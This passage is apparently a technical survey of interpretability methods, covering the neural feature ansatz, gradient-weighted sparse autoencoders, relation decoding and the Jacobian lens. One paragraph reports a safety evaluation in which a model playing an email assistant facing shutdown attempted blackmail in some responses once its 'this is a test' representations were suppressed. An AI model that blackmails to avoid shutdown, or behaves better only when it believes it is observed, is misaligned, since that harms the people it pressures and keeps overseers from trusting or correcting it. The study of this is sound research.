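where M is the gradient second-moment matrix for the input of the layer with weights W, and α is some positive power. An ansatz is an assumed form that later work is supposed to justify. The original preprint used α = 1. If the ansatz holds, a trained network's weights show which directions later layers read, and M can reveal the structure of the first layer without access to the weights.

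Some agreement between the matrices is inevitable. The Jacobian with respect to the layer's input is B(x)W, where B(x) is the Jacobian of everything after the multiplication by W. Therefore

M = WᵀKW, where K = average of B(x)ᵀB(x)

If W removes a direction, M also removes it. If later computation responds equally to all directions, K is a multiple of the identity and the ansatz holds with α = 1 for any W. *Feature learning as alignment* (2024) uses a similar decomposition to restate the ansatz as an alignment between the weights and the gradients backpropagated to the layer.

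Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. After they subtracted the initial weights from W, the median correlation between the entries of WᵀW and M was above 0.85. In networks trained on photographs of celebrity faces, the first-layer correlation was at least 0.97 for all four attributes they report, including smiling and wearing a necktie.

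They also used M to find out what a network relied on. One network detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, but M gave large values to pixels around the eyes. When the researchers replaced the lips in every test image with one person's lips, accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points. Replacing the eye region M had identified reduced accuracy by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance. This is strong evidence that M had picked out what the network used, because the test made large changes to the images and did not rely on the Jacobian's predictions.

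M can also let methods learn features when they normally don't. A recursive feature machine fits a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between data points, and computes M for the fitted function. It then uses M to stretch the inputs along the important directions, fits the kernel method again, and repeats. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) applies this approach, with α = 1/2, to modular arithmetic. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) gives a guarantee for functions that depend on only a few directions.

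### Why the ansatz holds, and where it fails

The ansatz has a proof for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by L weight matrices in sequence. If training starts with "balanced" weights, meaning that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ and likewise for every other neighbouring pair, idealized gradient descent preserves the balance. For two layers,

M = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

and so W₁ᵀW₁ is the square root of M. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that α = 1/L for L layers. For example, if each of three layers doubles the input along some direction, the output changes by a factor of 8, so M is 64 along that direction. The cube root of 64 is 4, which matches the 2² in W₁ᵀW₁. They also prove that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, leads to the same result when the initial weights aren't balanced.

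The proof doesn't extend to every non-linear network. Tansley and colleagues consider ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), with inputs spread evenly over the four combinations of signs. A network can compute this with two hidden units, one reading x1 and the other x2, so WᵀW is the identity matrix. Each unit is on half the time and both are on a quarter of the time, so M has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5), which is the running example's matrix divided by four. M has unequal eigenvalues, so no positive power of M is proportional to WᵀW.

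Adding a third unit that reads x1 + x2 but has no effect on the output gives WᵀW rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the ansatz then holds exactly. Since this unit produces the agreement without affecting the output, proportionality alone is not evidence that all of a layer's weights contribute to the output.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive an alternative from the fact that the gradient of the training objective is zero when training has converged. Let h be a layer's input, ∇ℓ the gradient of the loss with respect to h, and λ the strength of the weight decay. Setting the gradient with respect to W to zero and multiplying by Wᵀ gives

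WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average of (∇ℓ)hᵀ

The new formula needs no adjustable power. In networks with five hidden layers trained on two image datasets, its right-hand side generally matched WᵀW better than M did. But it is a poor guide during most of training, because its derivation applies only at the end. For some kernel methods, the new formula and M combine the data in similar ways, which helps explain why the ansatz usually works. Recursive feature machines built on the two formulas also performed almost equally well across 120 tabular datasets, with average accuracies of 85.2% for the new formula and 85.1% for M. A kernel method without feature learning averaged 83.7%.

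Boix-Adsera and colleagues also construct a case where the ansatz fails. A network learns the function 0.02 x1 x2 + x3 x4, but nearly every training input is (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input the gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so M is concentrated on x1 and x2. About one input in 100,000 comes from a wider range, and the network needs much larger weights for x3 and x4 to fit those inputs. The cosine similarity between WᵀW and M was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the new formula.

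*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) finds a less contrived mismatch in ReLU networks trained to reproduce a function that depends on 6 to 12 directions. The subspace spanned by those directions accounted for 83% to 90% of the sum of M's eigenvalues, but only 29% to 50% of the squared weights. Much of the first layer therefore amplified directions that barely affected the output. This rules out simple proportionality in these networks. Raising M to a power below one might reduce the gap, since it makes the eigenvalues more equal, but the experiment did not test this. For most purposes, computing M is safer than inferring it from the weights.

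### Dictionaries trained on downstream effect

Like the singular vectors of a single Jacobian, the eigenvectors of M can't outnumber the layer's dimensions. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can contain more directions than that, but the usual training objective doesn't depend on the later layers. It minimizes |e|², the squared length of the reconstruction error e, plus a penalty for using many dictionary features at once. An error in a direction that later layers don't read therefore adds as much to the loss as an equally large error in a direction that determines the model's answer. In the example with the ignored input x3, an autoencoder would use most of its capacity to reconstruct x3.

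*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) changes the objective to penalize the KL divergence between the model's original prediction and its prediction when the activation is replaced with its reconstruction. The model's weights stay fixed. For a small error, this penalty is about half the squared size of the output change under the Fisher metric. It therefore treats errors as M would if M used that metric, but separately for each input. Because the method runs the model on the actual reconstruction, it also accounts for large errors for which the linear approximation fails.

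Braun and colleagues trained autoencoders at the sixth layer of GPT-2 small. They compared three that raised the model's loss by similar amounts.

| Training objective | Features active per token | Dictionary features in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the prediction | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the prediction and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

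The end-to-end autoencoders needed at most about half as many active features as the ordinary autoencoder. Giving the ordinary autoencoder a larger dictionary or more data did not noticeably close the gap. Many of its features therefore seem to describe variation in the activations that has little effect on the model's predictions. Training with the new objectives took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

A reconstruction trained only to match the model's prediction may produce it by a different route, for instance by exploiting a part of a later layer that the model normally uses for something else. Braun and colleagues found signs of this. Activations in the later layers differed much more from the originals than they did with an ordinary autoencoder, and the dictionary features were not robust across random seeds. Adding a penalty for errors in later activations largely fixed the mismatch in those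 layers, though it slightly reduced sparsity. The resulting features were at least as interpretable as those from an ordinary autoencoder.

A gradient-aware objective could instead replace |e|² with |J(x)e|², which doesn't require running the model on the reconstruction. But on a plateau, where J(x) is near zero, it would permit errors large enough to change the answer. The Jacobian sparse autoencoders of Farnik and colleagues use derivatives only to make connections between features sparse, so they don't favour features with a strong effect on the final prediction.

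### Strong directions and meaningful ones

M ranks directions by strength but does not identify what they represent. In one sense this is true of every unsupervised method, since somebody has to interpret a sparse autoencoder's features too. But M also discards information that an interpretation would need. For example, when the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, M is the identity matrix for three different computations: the product x1 x2, the function (x1² − x2²)/2, and a map that copies x1 and x2.

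Perpendicular singular vectors cause mixing at a single input, and averaging over data doesn't remove it. In the ReLU counterexample, one unit reads x1 and the other reads x2, but the eigenvectors of M point along x1 + x2 and x1 − x2.

A direction's strength can be a misleading measure of its importance. Tansley and colleagues give an example that, for one choice of its parameter, becomes 0.1 cos(100 x1) + x2. The cosine never moves the output more than 0.1 from its average, but it is so steep that M is about 50 for x1 and 1 for x2. Strength can also understate the importance of rare features. If later layers respond to a direction with a gain of 10 on 1% of inputs and don't respond to it otherwise, its average squared response is 1, the same as for a direction with a gain of 1 on every input. Many concepts in language are rare, so a ranking over general text could place an important but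 specialized feature low.

Choosing a narrower output is a partial answer. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) collects activations in a matrix H, stacks the Jacobians of a few chosen outputs in a matrix J, and takes the singular value decomposition of HJᵀ. A direction scores highly only if the activations vary along it and the chosen outputs respond to it. For a single layer, this ranks directions in the same order as whitening the activations and then taking the eigenvectors of M. The method differs from the local interaction basis mainly in using prompts and outputs for one task instead of general text and the whole next layer.

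He applied this to subject–verb agreement in six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The output was the model's preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was". He scored agreement by how often a plural prompt produced a stronger preference for the plural verbs than a singular prompt did, so chance is 0.5. In every model, one direction at a late layer was enough to preserve agreement. Keeping only this direction gave scores of at least 0.91, removing it gave at most 0.25, and reversing it gave at most 0.10. Reversing it also lowered one model's probability of "is" after "The key next to the cabinets" from 0.51 to 0.01. Neither PCA nor the unembedding direction passed both the test of keeping only one direction and the test of removing it.

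The direction here has a meaning, grammatical number, but that meaning comes from the choice of output. Schiffman acknowledges that his method must start with a precise hypothesis. The directions also largely overlap with those from a simpler method that contrasts activations on singular and plural prompts, so the Jacobian may add little for a concept that researchers can already name.

Choosing an output is less helpful when a task needs several directions. Schiffman also studied sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. At the last token he found a subspace of 7 to 21 dimensions that could reverse the answer, but removing it left the behaviour largely intact. He had to remove subspaces at two token positions to bring performance close to chance. Choosing an output explains what such a subspace is for, but not what each direction in it represents.

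M is more reliable as a check on features found by other methods. Given a direction v from a dictionary or a probe, vᵀMv estimates how strongly later layers respond to v. Comparing this with the variance along v shows whether the activations vary a lot in that direction while later layers barely respond to it. The estimate should include inputs where the supposed concept is present, because otherwise a rare feature will look like one that later layers don't read.

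## Averaging Jacobians over many inputs: the Jacobian lens

The gradient second-moment matrix M measures how strongly later layers respond to a direction, but not what they do in response. Averaging the Jacobian preserves what they do, because the result is still a map from activations to outputs. For the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) of the running example f(x1, x2) = (x1 x2, x1 + x2), the mean Jacobian has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1, 1). On average over those two inputs, a small increase in x1 or x2 raises the product by 1.5 times that increase and the sum by the increase itself. If the outputs are the words in a language model's vocabulary, each row of the mean matrix is a direction labeled with one word.

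### Relation decoding

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, averaged Jacobians to study how language models recall facts. Given the text "Miles Davis plays the", for example, a model predicts "trumpet". Let s be the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and let F(s) be the final-layer activation from which the model predicts the next word. For each relation, such as "plays the instrument", they approximated F with

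F(s) ≈ βWs + b

Here W is the mean of the Jacobian J(s) over eight examples of the relation, and b is the mean of F(s) − J(s)s over the same examples. The factor β is greater than 1 because W alone underestimated how much the output changes.

In the running example, averaging over (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives b = (−2, 0). With β = 1, the formula gives (4, 4) at the new input (2, 2), which is exactly right. At (3, 1), it gives 4 for the product, but the true value is 3.

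Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly on the open model GPT-J, and used only examples that the model completed correctly. For 48% of the relations, the linear map gave the same top token as the model for most subjects. It did better than both linear regression on eight examples and adding one fixed vector to s. But for the relation between a company and its CEO, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time.

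They also used an approximate inverse of W to change the model's answers. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they subtracted the final activation for Miles Davis from the one for a guitarist, applied the approximate inverse to the difference, and added the result to s.

Later work has tried to explain why some relations are much easier to decode than others. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) found a similar spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The linear map's output matched the model's 87.5% of the time for a country's capital, but only 7.5% of the time for a person's father. The paper cites earlier findings that the maps work better when subject and object often appear together in the training data, and that how well they work varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the relation.

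Their own explanation concerns the subject rather than the relation. They put each subject into the neutral prompt "… is known for", averaged Jacobians over other entities of the same type, and measured how high the model's eventual answer ranked in the result. This score used no information about the relation, yet across 28 relations its rank correlation with the linear map's success was 0.74. A relation seems to be easy to decode when the subject's activation already makes the answer prominent.

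Both papers score only the first token of an answer, which makes some of the successes less impressive than they look. When Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo which university a person attended, its answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people. They also chose the layer and β for each relation on the same subjects they used for scoring, so their percentages are somewhat optimistic.

### From one relation to the whole vocabulary

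Gurnee and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, extended this idea from one relation to everything a model might say. They introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, whose title alludes to a theory of conscious access in the brain. For each layer l, they compute the mean Jacobian

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

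where h_l,t is the residual stream at layer l and token position t. The average covers all source positions t, all target positions t′ from t onward, and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, which resemble pretraining text. It includes later positions because a concept can enter the activations well before the corresponding word appears in the output.

To get row i of the matrix, the researchers sum coordinate i of the target layer across all positions and run backpropagation once, rather than once for every pair of positions. A change at one position can affect only that position and later ones, so the gradient at position t is the sum of the terms with t′ ≥ t. Each sequence therefore takes as many backward passes as the residual stream has dimensions. In practice, they use the second-to-last layer as the target because including the last one sometimes made the results noisier.

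To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_l, apply the model's final normalization, and multiply by the unembedding matrix W_U:

scores = W_U norm(J_l h)

The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Apart from the normalization, a token's score is the dot product of h with one row of W_U J_l. These rows are the J-lens vectors, and under this definition they are the features. Each one is the same direction for every input and is labelled with a token.

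According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), a small step along a token's J-lens vector raises the token's average score across contexts more than a step of equal length in any other direction. This is because the vector is the average of the gradients of the token's score with respect to the activation, and each gradient is the direction that raises the score fastest in its own context.

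Unlike relation decoding, the J-lens has no constant term b, so it doesn't approximate the model's output for a particular input. In the running example, the mean Jacobian alone maps (2, 2) to (6, 4) instead of (4, 4). But the J-lens is meant to show what distinguishes one activation from another, and adding b would move the same words up in every list.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, an older method, applies the final normalization and unembedding directly to a middle-layer activation, which is the same as setting J_l to the identity matrix. It works well in the last layers but worse in earlier ones, which represent concepts along different directions.

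*J-Space* (2026) compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", so the model has to identify the spider before it can say anything about it. The logit lens showed general continuations such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers, and "spider" only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24.

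The tuned lens is more similar to the Jacobian lens, since it also uses one matrix per layer (plus a constant vector). But researchers train it to predict the model's final output from the activation, so it can use any cue that improves the prediction. Suppose an output depends only on x1, and x2 almost always equals x1 in the data. A trained predictor can use either one, even though the Jacobian is zero for x2.

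Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens often shows the answer without the intermediate steps. On a prompt that required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of Mars and then its colour, the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onward. The logit lens listed "Mars" and "red", but before 58% depth it gave only meaningless fragments.

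They also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known hidden intermediate concepts. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did on all six sets. Its advantage over the logit lens was modest on two sets, including the multi-step factual questions, and substantial on the other four. On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens directions for the hidden concepts changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the other lenses' directions.

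However, through most of the network, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because they want to find intermediate concepts rather than predict the output. Their argument is reasonable, but it means that checking the J-lens against the model's next token can't validate it. The evidence has to come from prompts with a known intermediate concept or from interventions.

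### The J-space

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so the J-lens vectors can span the whole stream. If we could combine them freely, we could write any activation as a sum of them in infinitely many ways, so the decomposition would be uninformative.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, with no negative weights. The J-space is the set of all activations of the form

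a1 v1 + a2 v2 + … + ak vk, with every weight a ≥ 0

where v1, …, vk are any k J-lens vectors. They usually set k to at most 25. Given an activation, they use an algorithm called gradient pursuit to look for the combination that fits it best. This combination is the activation's J-space component, and the rest is its non-J-space component.

Despite its name, the J-space isn't a linear subspace. Suppose a two-dimensional stream has the J-lens vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.7, −0.7), and k = 1. The J-space then consists of three rays from the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in it, but their sum (1, 1) is not, and neither is (−1, 0). For larger k, the rays become cones, one for each choice of k vectors. No single projection matrix removes the J-space from every activation, because the vectors to remove differ between activations.

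The researchers arrived at the figure of 25 by adding J-lens vectors one at a time until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would have. The median number was close to zero in roughly the first third of the layers, then rose to about 25. The number of ideas may be smaller, since vectors for several related words can describe one idea. That many J-lens vectors explained at most 10% more of the activations' variance than the same number of random directions did, so most of what an activation contains lies outside the J-space.

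### Swapping one concept for another

The main intervention swaps two concepts in an activation and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers put the J-lens vectors of the two concepts into the columns of a matrix V and find the weights c for which Vc is closest to the activation. They then swap the two weights. For example, if the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (3.6, 0.8, 5), then the weights are 3 for "spider" and 1 for "ant". Swapping them gives (2.8, 2.4, 5). The third coordinate stays at 5 because both vectors are zero there.

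In the first experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. In one case the model chose soccer, but after they swapped the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", it named rugby. Across fourteen categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

This result is unsurprising on its own, because the method selects directions by their effect on the output. To test whether other representations of the same concept work as well, the researchers obtained concept vectors without the J-lens by recording the activation after "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping along it succeeded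 in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

A second experiment used questions with a hidden intermediate step. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet's answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer. On 50 such questions, the swap produced the answer matching the new intermediate in 54% of trials with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

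The researchers repeated the split on 90 questions. This time they averaged activations over prompts that implied the same intermediate in different ways, and subtracted the average over all intermediates. The J-space part typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance.

| Directions swapped | Chosen item: new item in top five | Hidden step: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
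| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space weights held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

The 59% and 5% in the first experiment come from changes that the researchers rescaled to the same length. A part with 6.5% of the variance is naturally about a quarter as long as the remainder, so rescaling makes it almost four times longer relative to the remainder. The comparison therefore shows that J-space directions have much more effect per unit of length, but not what share of the concept's normal effect they carry.

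The swap in the spider experiment could have changed the answer directly if the J-lens vector for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8". The researchers tested this by swapping either the intermediate concepts, such as the animal, or the answers at different depths. Swapping intermediates took effect earlier than swapping answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which is good evidence that the model uses the animal before it computes the number of legs. An arithmetic example showed a similar order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens of Opus 4.5 ranked 21 first, then 42, and finally 49, as the calculation requires.

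Swaps also change an activation by a large amount, so their success is evidence that the directions in a mean Jacobian can matter for changes much larger than the tiny steps that define a derivative.

### Where swaps fail or have no effect

If a J-lens vector represents a concept in general, the same swap should work in many questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In a larger test of sixteen question types about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the right answer for the new concept in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps failed mostly when the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly present in the activation. This happened most often with number words, which may mean the model represents small numbers along other directions.

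Some tasks don't seem to depend on J-lens vectors. The researchers gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings in both cases, so a word's presence in a reading doesn't show that the model is using it for the task.

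Removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to say, had similarly selective effects. When the researchers did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell almost to zero, but performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely changed.

They also used removal in a safety test, in which the model plays an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the executive plans to shut it down. Without any intervention, Sonnet explicitly called the situation a test in 71% of responses and never attempted blackmail. With the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" removed, it called the situation a test in 3% of responses and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

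This is weaker evidence about the model's internal beliefs than it appears. Removing those vectors also makes the model less likely to write the corresponding words, and not mentioning a test may by itself change the rest of the response. A useful control would block the same words at the output and leave the activations unchanged.

### How widely the weights read these directions

If later parts of the model use J-lens vectors for many purposes, its weights should respond to them more strongly than to other directions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by feeding one unit vector at a time into the next layer's MLP and measuring the length of the output. They scaled the results so that the median response to random directions was 1. The response to J-lens vectors was about 1 in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the middle layers, and fell again near the end. The response to the directions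 that individual neurons in the previous MLP write to the residual stream was about 1 throughout.

This test feeds the direction into the MLP by itself, whereas M averages derivatives at real activations. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP could respond differently when the rest of the activation is present.

High scores also result partly from how the J-lens works. A J-lens vector is J_lᵀ times a row of the unembedding matrix, and this multiplication magnifies the input directions to which the mean Jacobian responds strongly. The next MLP is part of the computation that J_l summarizes, so we should expect it to respond to J-lens vectors more than to random directions. A harder test would compare J-lens vectors with the top singular vectors of J_l, which have strong effects but no connection to particular words.

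The tests on attention include a better control. The researchers looked for attention heads that amplify a set of directions when copying information between positions and keep those directions distinct from one another. For one comparison, they rotated all the J-lens vectors together, which changes their directions but preserves their lengths and the angles between them. The best heads for the real vectors did clearly better on both measures than the best heads for the rotated ones.

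They then switched off the best 1% of heads. In the most affected layers, only 67% of the top 25 tokens in the J-lens readings stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads from the same layers. The model's next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. In a separate experiment, they added a J-lens vector to the activations and asked the model whether it detected an inserted thought. It named the right concept 54% of the time normally and 9% with the best heads switched off.

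Gurnee and colleagues repeated the MLP test with the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The directions that aligned best with the J-space produced the strongest responses, and in some early-middle layers they scored higher than the J-lens vectors. The researchers think this suggests that J-lens vectors only approximate the directions the model uses.

### What changes when the recipe changes

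Gurnee and colleagues varied the definition of the J-lens by taking the median instead of the mean over prompts, ending at the last layer instead of the second-to-last, and holding the attention patterns fixed during differentiation. None of these changes made a large difference. Holding attention fixed sometimes strengthened the effect of removing a direction, while using the mean and ending at the second-to-last layer was slightly better at finding hidden concepts.

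They also varied the number of prompts from 1 to 1,000. The J-lens outperformed the logit lens and the tuned lens with as few as ten prompts, and adding more brought modest gains. The method therefore needs much less compute than the default settings suggest.

The choice of target positions matters more. An interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the paper pointed out that, on the paper's own tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured improvement comes from including effects on later tokens. This makes sense for factual recall, because a model that reads "Michael Jordan" may retrieve "basketball" long before the word is likely to appear, and the concept's effect on the next token can be small. The same-position versions may still help in earlier layers. The tests could miss this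 advantage because they count a concept as found if it ranks highly at any layer, including later ones where the logit lens also works.

The reviewer also argued that J-lens vectors are not canonical. Probes and sparse autoencoders are other ways to look for the same intermediate concepts, and an average derivative over general text is a crude estimate of any one concept's direction. We should therefore expect the readings to include some false positives and miss some concepts. Errors are likely to matter more in interventions, because removing an imperfect direction leaves part of the concept behind, and adding one also adds the error. The reviewer concluded that the J-lens is better for suggesting hypotheses about a model than for confirming them.

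### Single tokens and early layers

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can name only concepts that correspond to single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and "photosynthesis" appears at best as the fragment "phot". On a set of questions whose hidden concepts were one to four tokens long, the J-lens became much worse at reading and swapping the concepts as their length increased. A reading is also an unordered list, so one that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them.

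Gurnee and colleagues built an extension called the template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write short passages that naturally lead up to it, and averaged the model's activations at the points where the word would come next. They subtracted the average for all the other words and whitened the result. The resulting vectors worked about equally well for words of any length. Swapping the "Tchaikovsky" vector with the "Beethoven" vector changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. However, the template lens doesn't measure causal effects, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips the intermediate steps and shows the answer.

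In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readings are mostly noise. These layers may not yet contain concepts that the model could put into words, or they may contain such concepts but the mean Jacobian fails to recover them across so many later layers.

An experiment that didn't use the J-lens gives some support to the first explanation. The researchers replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually changed the proportions. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about layer 38, where the J-lens starts to give meaningful readings, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The model's processing does change at that depth, but earlier layers may still contain concepts in a form the J-lens misses. Even in the middle layers, the researchers couldn't make sense of some readings,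 and they have not measured how often this happens.

### Replications on open models

Anthropic's main experiments use its own Claude models, whose weights are not public, so other researchers have repeated some of the experiments on open models. *JLence*, a software reimplementation of the method, was run on a single Apple computer for two Qwen2.5 models and two Gemma 2 models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. Computing the full set of matrices took about 90 seconds for the smallest model and 20 minutes for the largest, with fewer prompts than Anthropic used.

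One test used a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. In Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between 11th and 61st in the whole vocabulary at layers 8 to 10. The logit lens ranked it below 50,000th in the middle of the network, and didn't rank it highly until about layer 22. The France–China swap also worked in Gemma 2 9B, where it changed the most likely capital from Paris to Beijing, and changed the language, continent and currency to match.

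The project also checked whether the same swap left the answer to a question about Germany unchanged. It did in Qwen2.5-7B, but in Gemma 2 9B, "Berlin" had a probability of 0.58 before the swap and "Beijing" had a probability of 0.72 after it. The swap in Gemma therefore seems to have replaced something closer to "European country" than "France". This control is important because a successful swap on a question about France can't distinguish between the two.

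*JLence* did not reproduce the selective effects at any model size it tested. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer about the language of a passage, but also made it continue the passage in French. In Gemma 2 9B, removing a fixed 40-dimensional subspace built from the main J-lens directions reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, while removing a random subspace of the same size reduced it by 31.8%. A fixed subspace approximates the J-space poorly, because the J-space isn't a subspace. But removing the active vectors separately for each input, as Anthropic did, didn't selectively harm reasoning in the Qwen models either. The selective effects may appear only in larger models, as the project suggests, or they may depend on details of Anthropic's procedure. Many of the project's positive results come from single prompts, so they confirm that the effects exist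 in open models but not how common they are.

The invited reviewer and two collaborators also replicated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a J-lens made from 25 prompts. On some questions, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so it is less clear for those questions that the intermediate swap works by changing a separate, earlier step.

Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, used J-lens matrices that others had already computed for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each question, they found the token that most often ranked first across the last ten layers, and pushed the activations in both directions along that token's J-lens vector until the answer changed. On all five sets of questions, wrong answers changed after smaller pushes than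 correct ones did. The size of the push distinguished wrong answers from correct ones with scores between 56 and 75, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

This confirms that J-lens vectors can systematically change the output of open models. It is weaker evidence that averaging Jacobians helps, because the interventions were in the last ten layers. In Claude, the J-lens and the logit lens nearly coincide in the final layers. If the same is true of these models, pushing along the logit lens's directions might have given similar results.

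## What averaging keeps and what it loses

A mean Jacobian can lose an operation that the network performs on every input. In the running example f(x1, x2) = (x1 x2, x1 + x2), suppose that x1 and x2 are independent and that each is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The product's row of the Jacobian is (x2, x1), which takes the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, so it averages to zero. The sum's row is always (1, 1). The mean Jacobian therefore has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), which describe the sum perfectly but leave out the product.

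The gradient second-moment matrix M keeps the product because it squares each response before averaging. The mean Jacobian preserves the sign of each effect, so effects with opposite signs cancel.

How much they cancel depends on the data. If x1 and x2 have means m1 and m2, the first row of the mean Jacobian is (m2, m1). On a dataset where x1 averages 0 and x2 averages 0.8, the row is (0.8, 0), so the product appears to depend on x1 alone. Swapping the averages makes it appear to depend on x2 alone.

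Averaging preserves the average first-order effect exactly, so *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* can call a J-lens vector the steepest direction for its token's average score. When x1 and x2 are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, the average first-order effect on their product is zero in every direction, so no direction is steepest.

*REVEAL* (2026) points out that averaging Jacobians of the residual stream is not the same as averaging derivatives of the logits, because the model's final normalization divides by a number that depends on the context. Suppose a step raises a token's score by 1 in one context and lowers it by 1 in another, and normalization then divides the score by 1 in the first context and by 2 in the second. The mean Jacobian gives an effect of 0, but the logit rises by 0.25 on average, if we ignore the step's effect on the divisors.

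### Dependence on the fitting texts

Researchers average over generic texts, as in *U-Space* (2026), to remove the influence of any particular prompt. But a collection of generic texts has its own averages, like m1 and m2 in the example.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, measured how much this matters. They computed J-lenses for two open models from web texts in different languages, with 100 texts per lens, and applied them to the same activations from 80 prompts. In Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens for 64% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses computed from different texts in the same language did so for only 1% to 10%. In Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens for 51% to 80% of the prompts, and using 300 texts per lens made little difference.

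More text of the same kind therefore doesn't remove the dependence. This fits with *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), which computed lenses for a vision-language model from 1 to 1,000 prompts. The broad pattern of similarity between layers was visible with a single prompt and close to the final result with 100.

Many of the disagreements are about a word's language rather than its meaning. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. To compare such readings, He and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix, which gave them features that related tokens share. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the two lenses' top tokens differed on 51% of the prompts, but the same feature contributed most to both top scores on 75%.

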